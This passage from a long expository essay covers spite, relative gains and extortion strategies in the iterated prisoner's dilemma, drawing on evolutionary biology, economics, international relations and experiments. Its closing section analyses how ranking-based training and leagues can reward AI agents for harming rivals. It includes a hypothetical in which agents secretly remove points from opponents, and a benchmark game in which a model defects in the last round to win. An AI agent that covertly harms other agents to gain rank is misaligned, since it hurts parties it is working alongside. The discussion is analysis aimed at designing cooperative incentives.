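A large field protects cooperation only if some other entrants cooperate, since a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors always comes last. The derivation also treats all rivals as equally important. If two entrants are tied for first and have only their match against each other left, neither can gain on the other anywhere else, so λ between them is 1 even in a field of 63.

### Spite in small populations

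Biologists studying genes reached the same weight. William Hamilton, who later wrote a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* with Axelrod, had explained why animals help their relatives. Hamilton's rule is that natural selection favours an act if −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their genetic relatedness. If the act harms the recipient, B is negative, so a costly harmful act can spread only if R is negative too.

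In 1970 Hamilton suggested how this could happen. He measured an animal's relatedness to others against the average similarity in the whole population, itself included. Since an animal is identical to itself, it raises that average, and the others fall slightly below it. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) shows that in a population of N the relatedness to a random other member is −1/(N − 1). An animal that gives up c to inflict a loss b on others at random therefore gains in relative terms if b/(N − 1) is greater than c. The alternating newcomer gives up 1.1 to inflict a loss of 3.9, so it meets this condition only when N is 4 or less.

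Patel and his co-authors dispute whether such harm is spite. In a population of constant size, when one animal loses offspring, more of the others' offspring can survive, including those of the animal that did the harm. Once they count this benefit as part of C, selection favors harming others at random only if the animal ends up with more surviving offspring than it would otherwise have had, which they call selfish. They count harm as spite only if the animal directs it at individuals less related to it than those who benefit.

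Their main example is a model of animals that hold territories larger than they need. Earlier biologists interpreted this as spite, because it keeps others from breeding. In the model, the stable territory size is 1/(aN), where a is the cost of each extra unit of territory and N is the population size, so doubling the population halves the territory. Patel and colleagues find the same size as the earlier work, but they also find that the animal gains from it. Which interpretation fits a tournament depends on what the players want. The alternating newcomer loses points but gains places, so its play is spiteful if the goal is points and selfish if the goal is rank.

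Competition may involve only part of a species. Patel and colleagues mention male fig wasps, which compete for females inside a single fig. For them, N is the number of wasps in the fig, which can be small even if many wasps live in the forest.

Schaffer (1988) brought the idea into game theory in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. Once everyone has adopted an evolutionarily stable strategy, a few players using a different one cannot displace it. John Maynard Smith's original version assumed an unlimited population whose members meet in pairs. Alger (2022) explains in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that players in that setting act as if each were maximising their own payoff, because a single newcomer has no noticeable effect on the average payoff. In a finite population a newcomer does have a noticeable effect, and Schaffer found that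 players using a stable strategy there act both to raise their own payoffs and to lower their competitors', and more so in smaller populations.

*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. When selection was strong, spite was rarer in populations of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20.

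Spite can raise earnings in a large population too, for a different reason. In Alger's example, two people fish in the same lake, and each one's effort lowers the other's return. If both care only about their own earnings, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that one of them counts half of the other's earnings as a loss (λ = 0.5), and the other knows it. The spiteful fisher then chooses 4.52, and the other cuts back to 3.87 because extra fishing has become less worthwhile. The spiteful fisher earns 16.02 and the other 14.98.

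Such fishers would spread while rare, although two of them together earn only 14.8 each. In this game, the stable value of λ is 0.2, even in an unlimited population. The advantage depends on the other person seeing the spite and backing down, which tit-for-tat never does. Alger reports that the advantage disappears when people cannot observe one another's preferences.

### Firms that copy their most profitable rival

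Schaffer argued in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms have market power, competition need not eliminate those that fail to maximise profit. A firm may do something that lowers its own profit but lowers its competitors' profits more, and so have a better chance of surviving than they do. Economists, following Milton Friedman, have often assumed that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit.

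In a market with two firms, one firm can get ahead of the other by reducing its own profit. Suppose the price is 100 minus the firms' combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output, both make 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If one firm raises its output to 45 while the other still makes 30, the price falls to 25. The first firm then earns 675 and its rival earns 450, so the first firm is 225 ahead even though it earns 225 less than before.

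If both firms make 45, the price equals the cost and neither earns anything, but neither can get ahead of the other by changing its output. If one firm made less, the price would rise above cost, and the other would earn more because it sells more. If one firm made more, the price would fall below cost, and that firm would lose more than the other because it sells more.

That argument works for any number of identical firms, since they all sell at the same price. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo studied firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the last period and occasionally make mistakes. According to Duersch and colleagues, he found that such firms end up in the long run at the competitive output, where price equals cost. They also report Burkhard Schipper's later finding that imitating firms earn more on average than competitors who always choose the most profitable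 reply to the latest outputs.

When firms compete on output, adding rivals does not dilute spite as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that produces more lowers the price for all its competitors at once. With N firms, each competitor's profit has a weight of 1/(N − 1) in a firm's relative profit, but the extra output harms all N − 1 competitors, so the weights add up to 1. A defection in a round robin harms only one opponent, so the protection that tit-for-tat gets from a large field depends on players meeting in pairs.

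As the number of firms grows, firms that maximise profit behave more like firms that try to stay ahead of their rivals. Two profit maximisers produce 60 units between them, compared with 90 for two firms that try to stay ahead. Fifteen profit maximisers produce 84.4 units between them.

In one of Axelrod's examples of cooperation, a firm charges high prices because it expects the only other major company in its industry to do the same. This suits both firms if each wants profit. But if each must earn more than the other to survive, there are only two competitors and neither has a reason to keep prices high.

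### Relative gains between states

Political scientists had a similar argument about international cooperation. Axelrod gave the example of two industrial countries that would both be better off if they removed their barriers to each other's exports, though each would rather keep its own barriers. He thought repeated dealings could solve such problems without a world government. Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that a government may refuse an agreement that benefits it if the other side would benefit more. The other side may later become an enemy, and its larger gains could make it more powerful.

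Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. He expected k to be lower between close allies than between states near war, but always above zero. The formula is equivalent to putting the weight λ = k/(1 + k) on the opponent's score. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat is stable if the two states expect to interact for at least 3 + 5k rounds on average.

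Grieco thought that states mainly wanted to avoid falling behind, but in the formula U rises with a lead as much as it falls with a deficit. If a state instead minds only the rounds in which its partner does better, defecting alone is still worth 5, joint cooperation 3 and joint defection 1, while cooperating alone is worth −5k. Axelrod's two ratios become 1/2 and 2/(3 + 5k), so a higher k never raises the required w and can lower it from 2/3 to 1/2.

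A state of this kind has a stronger reason not to break an agreement, because restoring it means accepting a round in which it falls behind. It is also more reluctant to enter an agreement with a partner it does not trust, because cooperating with a defector leaves it 1 + 5k points worse off than defecting would, compared with 1 point for a self-interested state.

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly between two states that care about little else, and that it weakens quickly as more states take part. With three states, if A and B cooperate with each other and both trade defections with C, then A and B get 4 points each in a round and C gets 2. If A and B also trade defections, all three get 2. By cooperating, A stays level with B and moves ahead of C, so even a state that cares only about its standing has something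 to gain.

If 20 equal states all cared only about their relative standing, each would put a weight of 1/19 on each partner's payoff, and an average of 3.3 rounds would be enough to sustain tit-for-tat. Real states are unequal, and governments watch some rivals much more closely than others. If a government puts nine-tenths of the weight on one rival, as each superpower might have done during the Cold War, λ towards that rival is 0.9, and tit-for-tat needs an average of 48 rounds. Snidal's argument is therefore much stronger for trade among many middling countries than for an arms agreement between two great powers.

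Robert Powell, also in 1991, questioned whether cooperation fails only when states care about relative gains. In his model, two states want only absolute gains, but a state that gains more can use its advantage to attack the other. If the cost of war is low enough to make an attack a real option, the state that would gain less has to refuse the agreement. If the cost is too high for either side to consider war, cooperation becomes possible again. Powell therefore attributes the weight a state puts on a rival's gains to its circumstances, and raising the cost of war can lower that weight without changing what governments want.

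Small groups of neighbouring countries are the least favourable case for cooperation. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's concept to countries in a confined region that can either divide resources peacefully or fight. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences rejected a wider range of peaceful divisions than players who maximised their own payoffs. Because this result comes from a model of evolution, it supports Grieco only if governments that fall behind their neighbours tend to disappear or copy them.

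### Experiments on the scale of competition

In an experiment, researchers can change the number of rivals without changing the game. Suppose 20 people play the prisoner's dilemma in ten pairs. If the higher scorer in each pair wins a prize, the partner is the only rival and λ is 1. If the prizes depend on how each person's score compares with the average of everyone else in the room, the partner is one of 19 rivals and λ is 1/19. Biologists call this difference the scale of competition, which is local when people compete with those they interact with and global when they compete with a wider population. *Spite and the scale of competition* argues that, in theory, local competition weakens altruism and also favours spite.

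*Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* (2006) tested the idea with unrelated people playing the prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes. They cooperated less when competition was more local. Its theory predicts the most cooperation when small groups interact repeatedly but compete for resources with a much larger population. Axelrod's tournaments met those conditions for tit-for-tat, because strategies played long matches in pairs but were ranked across the whole field.

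A person who defects in the prisoner's dilemma may simply want more points. *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others* (2016) removed that explanation by letting players spend money to make others lose more. Cash prizes went to the highest earners either in each set of partners (local competition) or in the whole session. In the first of three studies, players did more harm when the competition was local. The second study found the same when players had earned their money rather than been given it. In the third, players under local competition were more willing to harm members of their own group than outsiders, because they had to beat the people in their own group.

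Cason, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*, used a longer game with more choices. According to their published dataset, 156 people took part at the University of Amsterdam, in 26 groups of six. In each of 100 rounds, the computer randomly split each group into three pairs of a donor and a recipient. The donor saw the recipient's three most recent decisions and chose to help, snub or hurt the recipient, who made no choice that round. The three options had neutral colour names. Pay depended on rank, either within a participant's own group or across several groups, and averaged 20 euros in both versions.

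Cason and colleagues found that when people competed within their group, they often hurt others out of spite or in retaliation. When they competed across groups, they hurt others mainly to punish those who did not help, and they rewarded those who did, which sustained cooperation. The wider competition also changed how often people hurt others.

The payment rule helps explain why the contrast was so strong. Under local ranking, a group receives the same total in euros whether its members help or hurt one another, so the game is zero-sum in money even though it isn't in points. Under global ranking, a group that cooperates can move all its members up the table and push members of other groups down. Most real rivalries fall between these extremes. Colleagues competing for one promotion, for example, still share in their firm's success. The design also differs from a match of tit-for-tat, because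 donors met a randomly chosen group member each round and the person they hurt could not retaliate immediately.

In an experimental game with 1,205 participants, *Local Competition Amplifies the Corrosive Effects of Inequality* found that inequality increased conflict, destroyed wealth and led people to take more risks, and that these effects were larger when competition was local.

Research on conflict outside such tournaments is harder to interpret. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* describes a contest game in which people from Kenyan communities, including Luo and Kikuyu, faced an opponent from their own group, one from another group and a stranger. They invested more against opponents from their own group, as the theory of local competition predicts. But the difference was significant for defence and not for attack, which fits a fear of neighbours better than a wish to get ahead of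 them. The game did not vary the scale of competition, so it cannot show that scale caused the difference.

Competition between groups can also raise cooperation within them. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that such competition led to much higher contributions to a shared fund and higher average earnings, even when the experimenters formed new groups each round. However, Jordan et al. (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, found that giving groups a threshold to reach, without any rival, worked just as well. Some of the cooperation under global competition may therefore come from partners sharing a goal, as well as from each putting less weight on the other's score.

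## Strategies built to win matches, and strategies that never lose one

A player with only one rival has to outscore that rival to win. Always defect can't finish behind, but against an opponent who retaliates, both players earn about 1 point a move. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies that can win by far more, because the opponent earns more by cooperating than by retaliating.

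William Press, a computational scientist, found the first of them by accident while searching by computer for stable strategies. As he recalled in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, his program kept crashing at points that all lay on one plane. The program assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false at these points. Press took the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent him the general result a day later.

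### How one player can tie the two scores together

A strategy of this kind depends only on the last round and consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson called such strategies zero-determinant because their probabilities are chosen to make a certain matrix determinant equal zero. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler proof, which he credits to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. It relies on the same kind of cancellation as the proof that tit-for-tat cannot finish ahead.

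The table shows one of Press and Dyson's examples. The third column is the chance that the player cooperates next, minus 1 if the player cooperated on the last move.

| Last move | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | (Own points − 1) − 3 × (opponent's points − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the player cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the player defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
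| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long match the changes in the third column nearly cancel. Their total is the player's chance of cooperating at the end minus the chance at the start, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the average change per move approaches zero. Each entry in the last column is 26 times the entry beside it, so the last column must average zero too. Therefore:

player's average score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average score − 1)

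The opponent's strategy does not enter the argument, so no opponent can escape the relation by remembering more or by planning further ahead.

Press and Dyson call this extortion. An extorter's gain over joint defection is always χ times the opponent's gain, or own score − P = χ × (opponent's score − P), where χ is the extortion factor. If χ = 1, the two scores are equal. Tit-for-tat is the χ = 1 strategy that reacts most strongly to the last move, which fits Ueda's result that it equalises average scores in potential games. Press called tit-for-tat "one limiting case" of the extortionate strategies.

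An extorter's opponent scores most by cooperating on every move. In the example, the extorter then cooperates on 7 moves in 11 and defects on the other 4. The opponent averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points per move, and the extorter averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 3.73. Over 200 moves the extorter would finish about 364 points ahead, whereas no strategy can beat tit-for-tat by more than 5 points.

| Extortion factor χ | Extorter's score against full cooperation | Opponent's score |
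|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1 |

A greedier extorter gets more from an opponent who gives in, but the opponent has less reason to give in. As χ grows, the opponent's score for cooperating falls towards the 1 point a move that each player gets from joint defection.

Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score at any value from P to R. A player who cooperates with probability 0.8 after joint cooperation, 0.2 after joint defection and 0.4 in the other two cases holds every opponent to an average of exactly 2 points. An opponent who always cooperates gets 3 points on two-thirds of moves and 0 on the rest. An opponent who always defects gets 5 points on a quarter of moves and 1 on the rest. No player can fix its own score this way.

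### Giving in or refusing

Press and Dyson considered an opponent that gradually changes strategy, keeping any change that raises its own score. They simulated such opponents against an extorter with χ = 5. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many more they tried, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94.

An opponent who understands what the extorter is doing can also defect until the extorter offers better terms, as a player in the ultimatum game can reject a stingy split. With χ = 3, the extorter loses 3 points for every point the opponent gives up by refusing. If the opponent counts each of the extorter's points as a loss of λ, it prefers joint defection to giving in whenever λ is above 1/χ, which is 1/3 when χ = 3. An opponent who cares only about the margin between their scores would refuse any extorter.

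Hilbe et al. (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 people. Each played against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous, in a strong or a mild version, without knowing which kind it was. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, and the generous ones scored lower than theirs. But the generous programs earned more on average than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated less with extortionate programs, even though full cooperation would have earned those people the most.

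People give in to extortion more readily when they know they are playing a machine. In the experiments behind *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played long matches against opponents they knew were computers. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. The extortionate programs therefore earned more, and over half of them averaged more than the 3 points that joint cooperation earns, or the equivalent in that game. A plausible explanation is that people cared little or not at all about a computer's score, so they had no reason to refuse. If so, the earlier participants refused because they minded being exploited, not because they failed to find the best reply.

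People also use extortion themselves if the rules favour it. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports an experiment in which some players could earn a bonus for finishing ahead of their partner. With the bonus, extorters continued even when their partners tried to punish them. This resistance reduced extorters' earnings so much that extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. Without it, players turned to generous strategies.

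Power over a partner has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports an experiment in which one player had two partners and could periodically replace one of them with someone who was sitting out and earning nothing. Of the 29 players who had this power, 13 became extortionate. They cooperated in 37.1 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2 per cent. They earned 27.1 cents against 22.1 for the players who did not extort, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, so the two sides together earned slightly less when there was extortion.

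An opponent can also make extortion unprofitable by sticking to a fixed strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) calls such strategies "unbending" and finds several classes of them. Tit-for-tat, for example, forces equal average scores, while the extorter forces its own gain over joint defection to be χ times the opponent's. If χ is above 1, both can hold only if each player averages 1 point. If the χ = 3 extorter from the table opens by cooperating, the first joint defection comes after about nine moves on average, and both players defect from then on. To average more than 1 point a move against tit-for-tat, an extorter has to lower χ to 1.

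ZDGTFT-2, a generous strategy whose average score always falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its opponent's, also keeps to a fixed rule. Combining that rule with the extortion relation gives the extorter an average of (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1), which is 3 points at χ = 1, 2.33 at χ = 2 and 2.2 at χ = 3. The extorter earns less as χ rises, although it still wins the match.

### What extorters earn in tournaments

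Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin also entered Extort-2, a strategy with an extortion factor of 2, in the 19-strategy tournament that ZDGTFT-2 won in 2012. The table shows where some of the strategies finished, according to Axelrod-Python.

| Strategy | Place by average score | Place by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 16 |
| RANDOM | 8 | 8 |
| Permanent retaliation | 10 | 11 |
| Hard majority (defects unless the opponent has mostly cooperated) | 13 | 5 |
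| Joss's program | 16 | 4 |
| Extort-2 | 18 | 2 |

Extort-2 won more matches than any strategy except always defect, which was also the only strategy to score less. Extort-2 scored poorly because of the opponents it faced. It would earn 3.5 points a move against a player who always cooperates, but it ends up in joint defection with opponents that always retaliate, such as tit-for-tat.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same in a much larger tournament of 204 strategies, with 2,000 moves per match.

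| Strategy | Place by score | Points per move | Matches won | Moves on which both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best computer-trained strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Extort-4 | 201 | 1.82 | 87% | 70% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Extort-4 won slightly more matches than Extort-2, whose extortion factor is half as large, but scored no more points. Both strategies did little better than always defect because most of their matches turned into mutual defection.

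Knight and colleagues also used the moves each strategy played to measure how close it came to extorting each opponent. As in other large fields, the best scorers exploited weak strategies but not one another. A strategy that looks only at the last move cannot be this selective, because it follows the same four probabilities against everyone. This qualifies Press and Dyson's result that remembering more does not help an opponent get around an extorter's rule within a single match, since in a varied field a longer memory lets a player work out whom to exploit.

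### Why population size decides between extortion and generosity

The tournament results have a counterpart in evolution, where strategies spread if they earn more than others in the same population. In the online discussion of his paper, Dyson noted an "extreme reversal of roles" between ZDGTFT-2, which scored many points but won few matches, and Extort-2, which did the reverse. He concluded that the strategy with the best outcome was the worst for evolution. He was treating match wins as the measure of evolutionary success, which is correct for a population of two but wrong for most larger ones.

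The two strategies' own rules fix their average scores against each other.

| | v. Extort-2 | v. ZDGTFT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Extort-2** | 1 | 2.33 |
| **ZDGTFT-2** | 1.67 | 3 |

Extort-2 beats ZDGTFT-2 by 0.67 points a move. But two players who use Extort-2 get only 1 point each a move, because each one's gain over joint defection must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing. Two players who use ZDGTFT-2 get 3 points each.

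Suppose N players meet in a round robin without self-play, some using the generous strategy ZDGTFT-2 and the rest using the extortionate strategy Extort-2. Each ZDGTFT-2 player's total score minus each Extort-2 player's is 2N/3 − 2 points per move, however many players use each strategy. The extorter leads by 0.67 with two players, they tie with three, and the generous player leads with four or more. With 15 players the generous player leads by 8, although it still loses every match with an extorter.

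Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that extortion does not last in an evolving population, because extorters score badly against one another. Extorters could avoid this by recognising one another and cooperating, but Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be short-lived, since opponents would evolve to counter the recognition.

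Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which strategies could hold a population once everyone had adopted them. They called a strategy robust if no newcomer has a better chance of taking over than 1/N, the chance that luck alone would give it. If the residents cooperate fully with one another and differences in payoff have only a weak effect on who gets copied, a newcomer does no better than chance when:

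(2N − 1) × newcomer's score ≤ (N + 1) × resident's score + (N − 2) × R

Both scores come from matches between a newcomer and a resident. With N = 2 the last term vanishes, and the condition requires only that the newcomer not outscore the resident. In a very large population the condition becomes 2 × newcomer's score ≤ resident's score + R, so residents can lose matches to a newcomer and still hold it off if they keep the newcomer's score far enough below R.

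This limits how generous a strategy can be. Suppose the resident's shortfall from R is always g times the newcomer's. In a population of N players, the strategy is robust if g is no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred. The limit approaches 2 but never reaches it, so ZDGTFT-2, with g = 2, is slightly too generous for any finite population. With two players the limit is 1, which allows no generosity. Stewart and Plotkin also proved that in any population of more than two, selection favours some generous strategy over any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't cooperate fully with its own kind, including extorters.

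They checked this by simulation, using a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs the player 1 point and gives the other 3. Players could adopt any strategy based on the last move. Except in very small populations, they spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. In the very small ones, extorters were common and generous strategies were nearly absent.

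Extorters may still help cooperation along. They can drift into a population that always defects, because everyone there scores 1 point a move, extorters included. A player who always cooperates scores nothing against always defect, but 1.91 points a move against an extorter with χ = 3, while extorters score only 1 against each other. Cooperators can therefore gain ground in a large enough population of extorters. For this reason, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, describe extorters as catalysts, which evolution passes through on the way to generosity.

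### Partners and rivals

*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) defines both kinds of strategy. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and if it gets less than R on average, so does its opponent. The opponent therefore cannot gain by departing from full cooperation. A competitive strategy, which later work calls a rival, never gets less than its opponent. Each definition must hold against every possible opponent.

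Always defect is a rival, and so are extorters that open with a defection. Tit-for-tat is a partner if w is above Axelrod's threshold, which is 2/3 with his payoffs. With the same payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is not a partner at any w below 1. Always defect alternately earns 5 and 1 points against it, averaging 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, discounting makes the alternating sequence worth more.

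Tit-for-tat is not a rival if the match has an expected end, because always defect beats it by 5 points. Any strategy willing to cooperate first can lose in the same way, so a rival must never be the first to cooperate. Since a partner must never be the first to defect, no strategy can be both. If all the players are rivals, none of them will cooperate first, so they all defect.

The first move stops mattering only if the match is endless and all moves count equally. Tit-for-tat is then both a partner and a rival, because it earns the mutual-cooperation payoff R against itself and the same average payoff as any opponent. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak add a third group, submissive strategies, which never get more than their opponent, and give always cooperate and tit-for-two-tats as examples. By that definition, tit-for-tat is also submissive in every prisoner's dilemma match where it makes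 no mistakes.

Partners and rivals are rare among all possible strategies, yet simulated populations spend much of their time playing strategies close to one or the other. Hilbe and colleagues found that partners do best when populations are large, cooperation is very profitable and errors are rare. Rivals do best in small populations and in games of few rounds, where partner strategies no longer exist.

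### Friendly rivals

Tit-for-tat is no longer both a partner and a rival when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move, they spend about a quarter of the match in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. A strategy that remains both a partner and a rival despite errors is called a friendly rival. It returns to full cooperation with copies of itself, and no opponent can outscore it in the long run.

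Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, note that no strategy with a memory of one round can do this. A short argument shows why. To keep cooperation going, the strategy must cooperate after joint cooperation. To avoid falling steadily behind always defect, it must defect after joint defection. Let a be its chance of cooperating after it alone cooperated, and b its chance after it alone defected. By the cancellation described above, over a long match:

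(1 − a) × share of moves on which it alone cooperated = b × share on which it alone defected

The strategy avoids being outscored only if b is no greater than 1 − a. Suppose two players who both use it are cooperating until one defects by mistake. In the next round, they both cooperate with probability ab and both defect with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Joint defection is at least as likely, because b is at most 1 − a and so a is at most 1 − b. Either outcome then lasts until the next mistake, so the pair spends at least as much time in joint defection as in joint cooperation.

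After both players defect, a player who remembers only one round can't tell whether the opponent is a determined defector or a cooperator recovering from an accident. A player who remembers more rounds can. Three rounds can unfold in 64 ways, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, strategies that prescribe a definite move after each. Using a supercomputer, Murase and Baek found in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) that a tiny fraction of these are friendly rivals. They singled out one, CAPRI, that people can follow without a computer. It cooperates while both players are cooperating, accepts punishment after defecting by mistake, punishes an opponent's defection once, returns to cooperation if either player offers it after joint defection, and defects in all other cases.

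If one of two CAPRI players defects by accident, the other defects on the next move while the first cooperates. Each has then scored 5 points once and 0 once, and both go back to cooperating. Lahno's Moderate Envy makes the same moves after such a slip, but it has to keep count of defections over the whole match.

Stewart and Plotkin's condition explains why CAPRI's robustness does not depend on the number of players or on how profitable cooperation is. A newcomer never scores more than a resident friendly rival in their match. Two players cannot average more than R, so the newcomer never scores more than R either. The left side of the condition, 2N − 1 times the newcomer's score, can be split into N + 1 parts no larger than the resident's score and N − 2 parts no larger than R, so the condition holds at every N.

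The guarantee concerns averages over an endless match. CAPRI opens by cooperating, so a player who always defects can still finish a few points ahead of it, as with tit-for-tat. Robustness also doesn't mean that friendly rivals will appear. In Murase and Baek's 2023 simulations of populations where everyone met everyone, friendly rivals played a minor part, because being only a partner or only a rival was usually enough. Longer memories made a difference once the population was divided into groups. Members of a small group gain by not being outscored by one another, and cooperative groups do better than uncooperative ones, so a strategy that cooperates without being outscored has an advantage.

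*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2021) generalises the five rules to n people who contribute to a shared fund. A player following them needs to remember 2n − 1 rounds, which is three in a two-player game and nine in a five-player game.

Murase and Baek checked rules exhaustively, but recent work uses machine learning to search for such strategies. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) trained programs on the points they earned against one another. This produced a strategy that looks back two rounds, which the paper calls memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It outscored a wide range of opponents in direct matches while still earning high payoffs, and it spread through simulated populations and made them more cooperative. This result covers only the opponents the strategy met, so it is weaker than a friendly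 rival's guarantee, which holds against every possible opponent. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) combines the same kind of training with evolutionary search.

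## What comparative training and selection does to AI agents

Developers train AI agents by adjusting them to earn more reward, and select them by keeping or copying the versions that perform best. Both steps often involve a comparison, in which an agent may have to beat an opponent, rise in a ranking or write the answer a judge prefers. Such methods reward spite only if one agent can improve its standing by lowering another's score. If each agent works on a separate task, it cannot hurt a rival, and ranking mainly changes how much risk is worth taking.

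### Four kinds of comparison

| Method | What it rewards | Can one agent lower another's score? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum self-play | Beating a copy or an earlier version of the same agent | Yes, because one side's gain is the other's loss |
| Leagues and populations | A high place among agents that play one another | Yes, if the agents share an environment |
| Preference votes and leaderboards | Writing the answer that a judge prefers | Usually not, because each agent answers separately |
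| Training on several attempts at one prompt | Scoring above the average attempt | No, because the model writes each attempt independently |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes self-play as critical to the success of superhuman systems such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Two Go players have no joint score to raise, so an agent loses nothing by trying only to win.

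The same scoring has a drawback in a game where both players can gain by cooperating. *Skill Issue* (2026), a test of whether language models' skills carry over between languages, includes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The two players exchange messages before each decision, and the one with the higher total wins. Two models that always cooperate draw 30–30, which counts the same as the 10–10 draw between two that always defect. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last beats one that always cooperates, 32 to 27.

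In a preference vote, a person or another model picks one of two answers to the same request, and a leaderboard ranks models by many such votes. An agent cannot make the other answer worse, so it can improve its chances only by making its own more appealing, honestly or not.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a language model writes several answers to one prompt, and the training rule makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The average is only a baseline, although the comparison resembles a contest. With G independent attempts, subtracting the average multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, before any rescaling, and leaves its direction unchanged. With eight attempts, the expected update is 7/8 as large, and the actual updates are less noisy.

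*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that replacing the group average with a fixed baseline, in GRPO and in a related method, significantly reduced performance, made training less stable and lowered accuracy in the later stages. Relative scoring is therefore useful here, and it gives no reason for spite unless the attempts share an environment where one can interfere with another.

### Leagues of 2, 4 and 100 agents

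In a league, a developer has many agents play one another and copies those that rank near the top. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get the chance to remove 100 points from an opponent's score undetected. A player rewarded for its own points has no reason to do this, but a player rewarded for its rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

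The number of points depends on the size of the league. In a league of N agents, an agent that wants to outscore the average rival should put a weight of 1/(N − 1) on each opponent's score, as with a newcomer among tit-for-tat players.

| Agents in the league | Weight on each rival's score (λ) | Most an agent can pay to cost one rival 100 points and still gain on the average rival |
|---|---|---|
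| 2 | 1 | 100 points |
| 4 | 1/3 | 33.3 points |
| 100 | 1/99 | 1.01 points |

In a league of 100 players, tit-for-tat is stable once matches average just over three moves. The threshold is almost the same for players who care only about their own points.

The weight is the same if the developer copies agents in proportion to their points instead of by rank. An agent's chance of being copied is then its share of all the points in the league. If all N agents have the same score, lowering one rival's score by a point raises that share 1/(N − 1) times as much as gaining a point does.

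A large league gives less protection against spite when one act harms everyone. Suppose 100 agents draw on the same resource, and one of them can use it up, taking 100 points from each of the others. That agent gains on its rivals if it loses fewer than 100 points itself, just as it would against a single rival. Oesterheld says size gives no protection when only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other. He guesses that spite matters little in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, and more in complex games.

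### How ranking rewards risk

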